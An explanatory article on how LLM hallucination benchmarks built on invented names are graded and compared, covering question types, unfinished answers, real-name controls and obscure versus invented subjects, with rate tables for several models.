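The judge's errors would be easy to check by hand. If Llama-3.1-405B answered once for each of the 1,950 names, the judge flagged about 44 answers, and one person could read them all in under half an hour to identify the false alarms. To look for misses, the same person could read 300 of the unflagged answers. If none were fabrications, misses would very likely make up less than 1% of the unflagged answers.

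### Which questions the test asks

Even with a perfect grader, the same model's hallucination rate would vary widely depending on the questions. In *PHANTOMBENCH*'s subset of 1,060 invented terms, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 33.30% of questions about whether a term existed and 87.26% of questions about what it meant. Its overall rate would be about 60% on a test with equal numbers of both, and about 74% on a test with three questions about meaning for every question about existence.

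The choice of question can also reverse a ranking. On the same terms, Llama 3.1 8B did worse than Gemma 2 9B when Jung and Gonen asked about existence (14.34% against 7.45%) but better when they asked for a date (0.94% against 4.53%). Some of this reversal may come from how the judge treats a plain "no", but different questions may also be harder for each model.

Jung and Gonen also asked some of the models where an invented term came from, what people use it for and how it relates to other terms. The models hallucinated more on these questions than on questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest this is because a question about a date or place needs a specific answer, while a question about a term's uses allows many plausible ones.

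This makes it hard to compare rates from different studies. *HalluLens* asks only for general information, with wordings such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?", so its rates are more comparable to *PHANTOMBENCH*'s rates for questions about meaning than to *PHANTOMBENCH*'s average over four question types. Even so, the two studies use different names and grading rules.

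### Unfinished answers

A rate based only on finished answers can hide how little of the test a model completed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B's published rate for questions about places at medium reasoning effort leaves out about three-quarters of its answers.

The lowest possible hallucination rate for all the answers assumes that none of the unfinished ones would have been hallucinations, and the highest assumes that all of them would. The table compares these ranges with the published rates at low effort, where the model finished over 99.8% of its answers.

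| Question about the term | Finished at medium effort | Rate among finished answers | Possible range for all answers | Rate at low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 97.92% | 2.42% | 2.4% to 4.5% | 4.06% |
| Meaning | 80.47% | 41.01% | 33.0% to 52.5% | 54.77% |
| Date | 51.04% | 30.50% | 15.6% to 64.5% | 55.01% |
| Place | 24.53% | 43.85% | 10.8% to 86.2% | 72.68% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that the model hallucinates less at medium effort than at low effort. For questions about meaning, this holds whatever the unfinished answers would have contained. For dates and places it might not, because the range of possible rates at medium effort includes the rate at low effort. The true medium-effort rate is unlikely to be at either end of that range, but the answers a model finishes may differ from those it doesn't. At high effort, GPT-OSS 20B finished none of its answers about dates,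 and Jung and Gonen sensibly published no rates for that setting.

### Controls with real names

A program that replies "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on any test that contains only invented names. To detect such a program, testers also ask about real things, where declining is usually a fault. A good model often declines to answer questions about invented names but rarely declines those about real things.

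Jung and Gonen used 984 common real terms and 1,041 common real entities as controls. Many of the models declined to answer far more often when a name was invented than when it was real. But the controls also showed that the three models with the best scores, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, were reluctant to answer in general.

Bang and colleagues' short Wikipedia questions can serve as a rough control, although the study has no matched controls. This table compares the two tasks for five of the 13 models.

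| Model | Accepts invented names | Declines real questions | Answers real questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.88% | 56.77% | 31.62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.18% | 83.09% | 8.73% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.94% | 56.68% | 18.96% |
| GPT-4o | 42.31% | 4.13% | 52.59% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.36% | 7.77% | 17.34% |

Llama-3.1-8B has the second-lowest false acceptance rate of all 13 models, but it barely distinguishes between invented and real names, declining about 87% of the questions about invented names and 83% of those about real ones. GPT-4o accepts three times as many invented names, but it is much more selective by this measure, declining 58% of the questions about invented names and 4% of those about real ones.

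The Wikipedia questions can be very hard. One is about who played flute on "Living in the Material World". A model that recognizes the song but doesn't know the flautist is right to decline, but Bang and colleagues count that as a false refusal because they assume the answer was in its training data. GPT-4o rarely declined, but 45.15% of the answers it attempted were wrong. A fair control has to use the same kind of question for real names as for invented ones, as Jung and Gonen did, and preferably include questions that most models can answer.

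### Invented names and obscure ones

Asking about common names shows whether a model is too cautious, but many users ask about obscure things, and models may hallucinate more about those than about invented ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 350 short questions, using the same templates for both. Some questions were about invented artworks and research papers. Others were about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

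The models declined more often when the artwork or paper was invented. They hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure, even though a guess about something real is sometimes right and a guess about something invented never is. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure things leave a few traces in the training data, enough to encourage a guess but too few to make it accurate. They show the rates only in a chart, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

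In the same study, GPT-5.2 declined to answer noticeably more often with its reasoning mode on, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. A result for one developer's reasoning models may therefore not apply to another's.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* leads with a different result from the same study: Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinates in nearly a third of cases even with web search. That figure comes from long conversations about real subjects and averages results from four fields. Three are measured by the share of claims that are false or unsupported, and the fourth, programming, by the share of responses that contain an error. The figure can't be compared with a rate for invented names, where each answer gets one label.

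Jung and Gonen propose invented names as a stand-in for rare real ones because models' abstention rates on the two are correlated. The experiment on artworks and papers can be consistent with that finding, since correlated rates can still differ. Suppose three models decline 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about invented things, and 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about obscure real ones. The rates are perfectly correlated, but every model declines 30 percentage points less often when the subject is real but obscure. Invented names could then show which model is more cautious about obscure subjects, while making all three look safer than they are.
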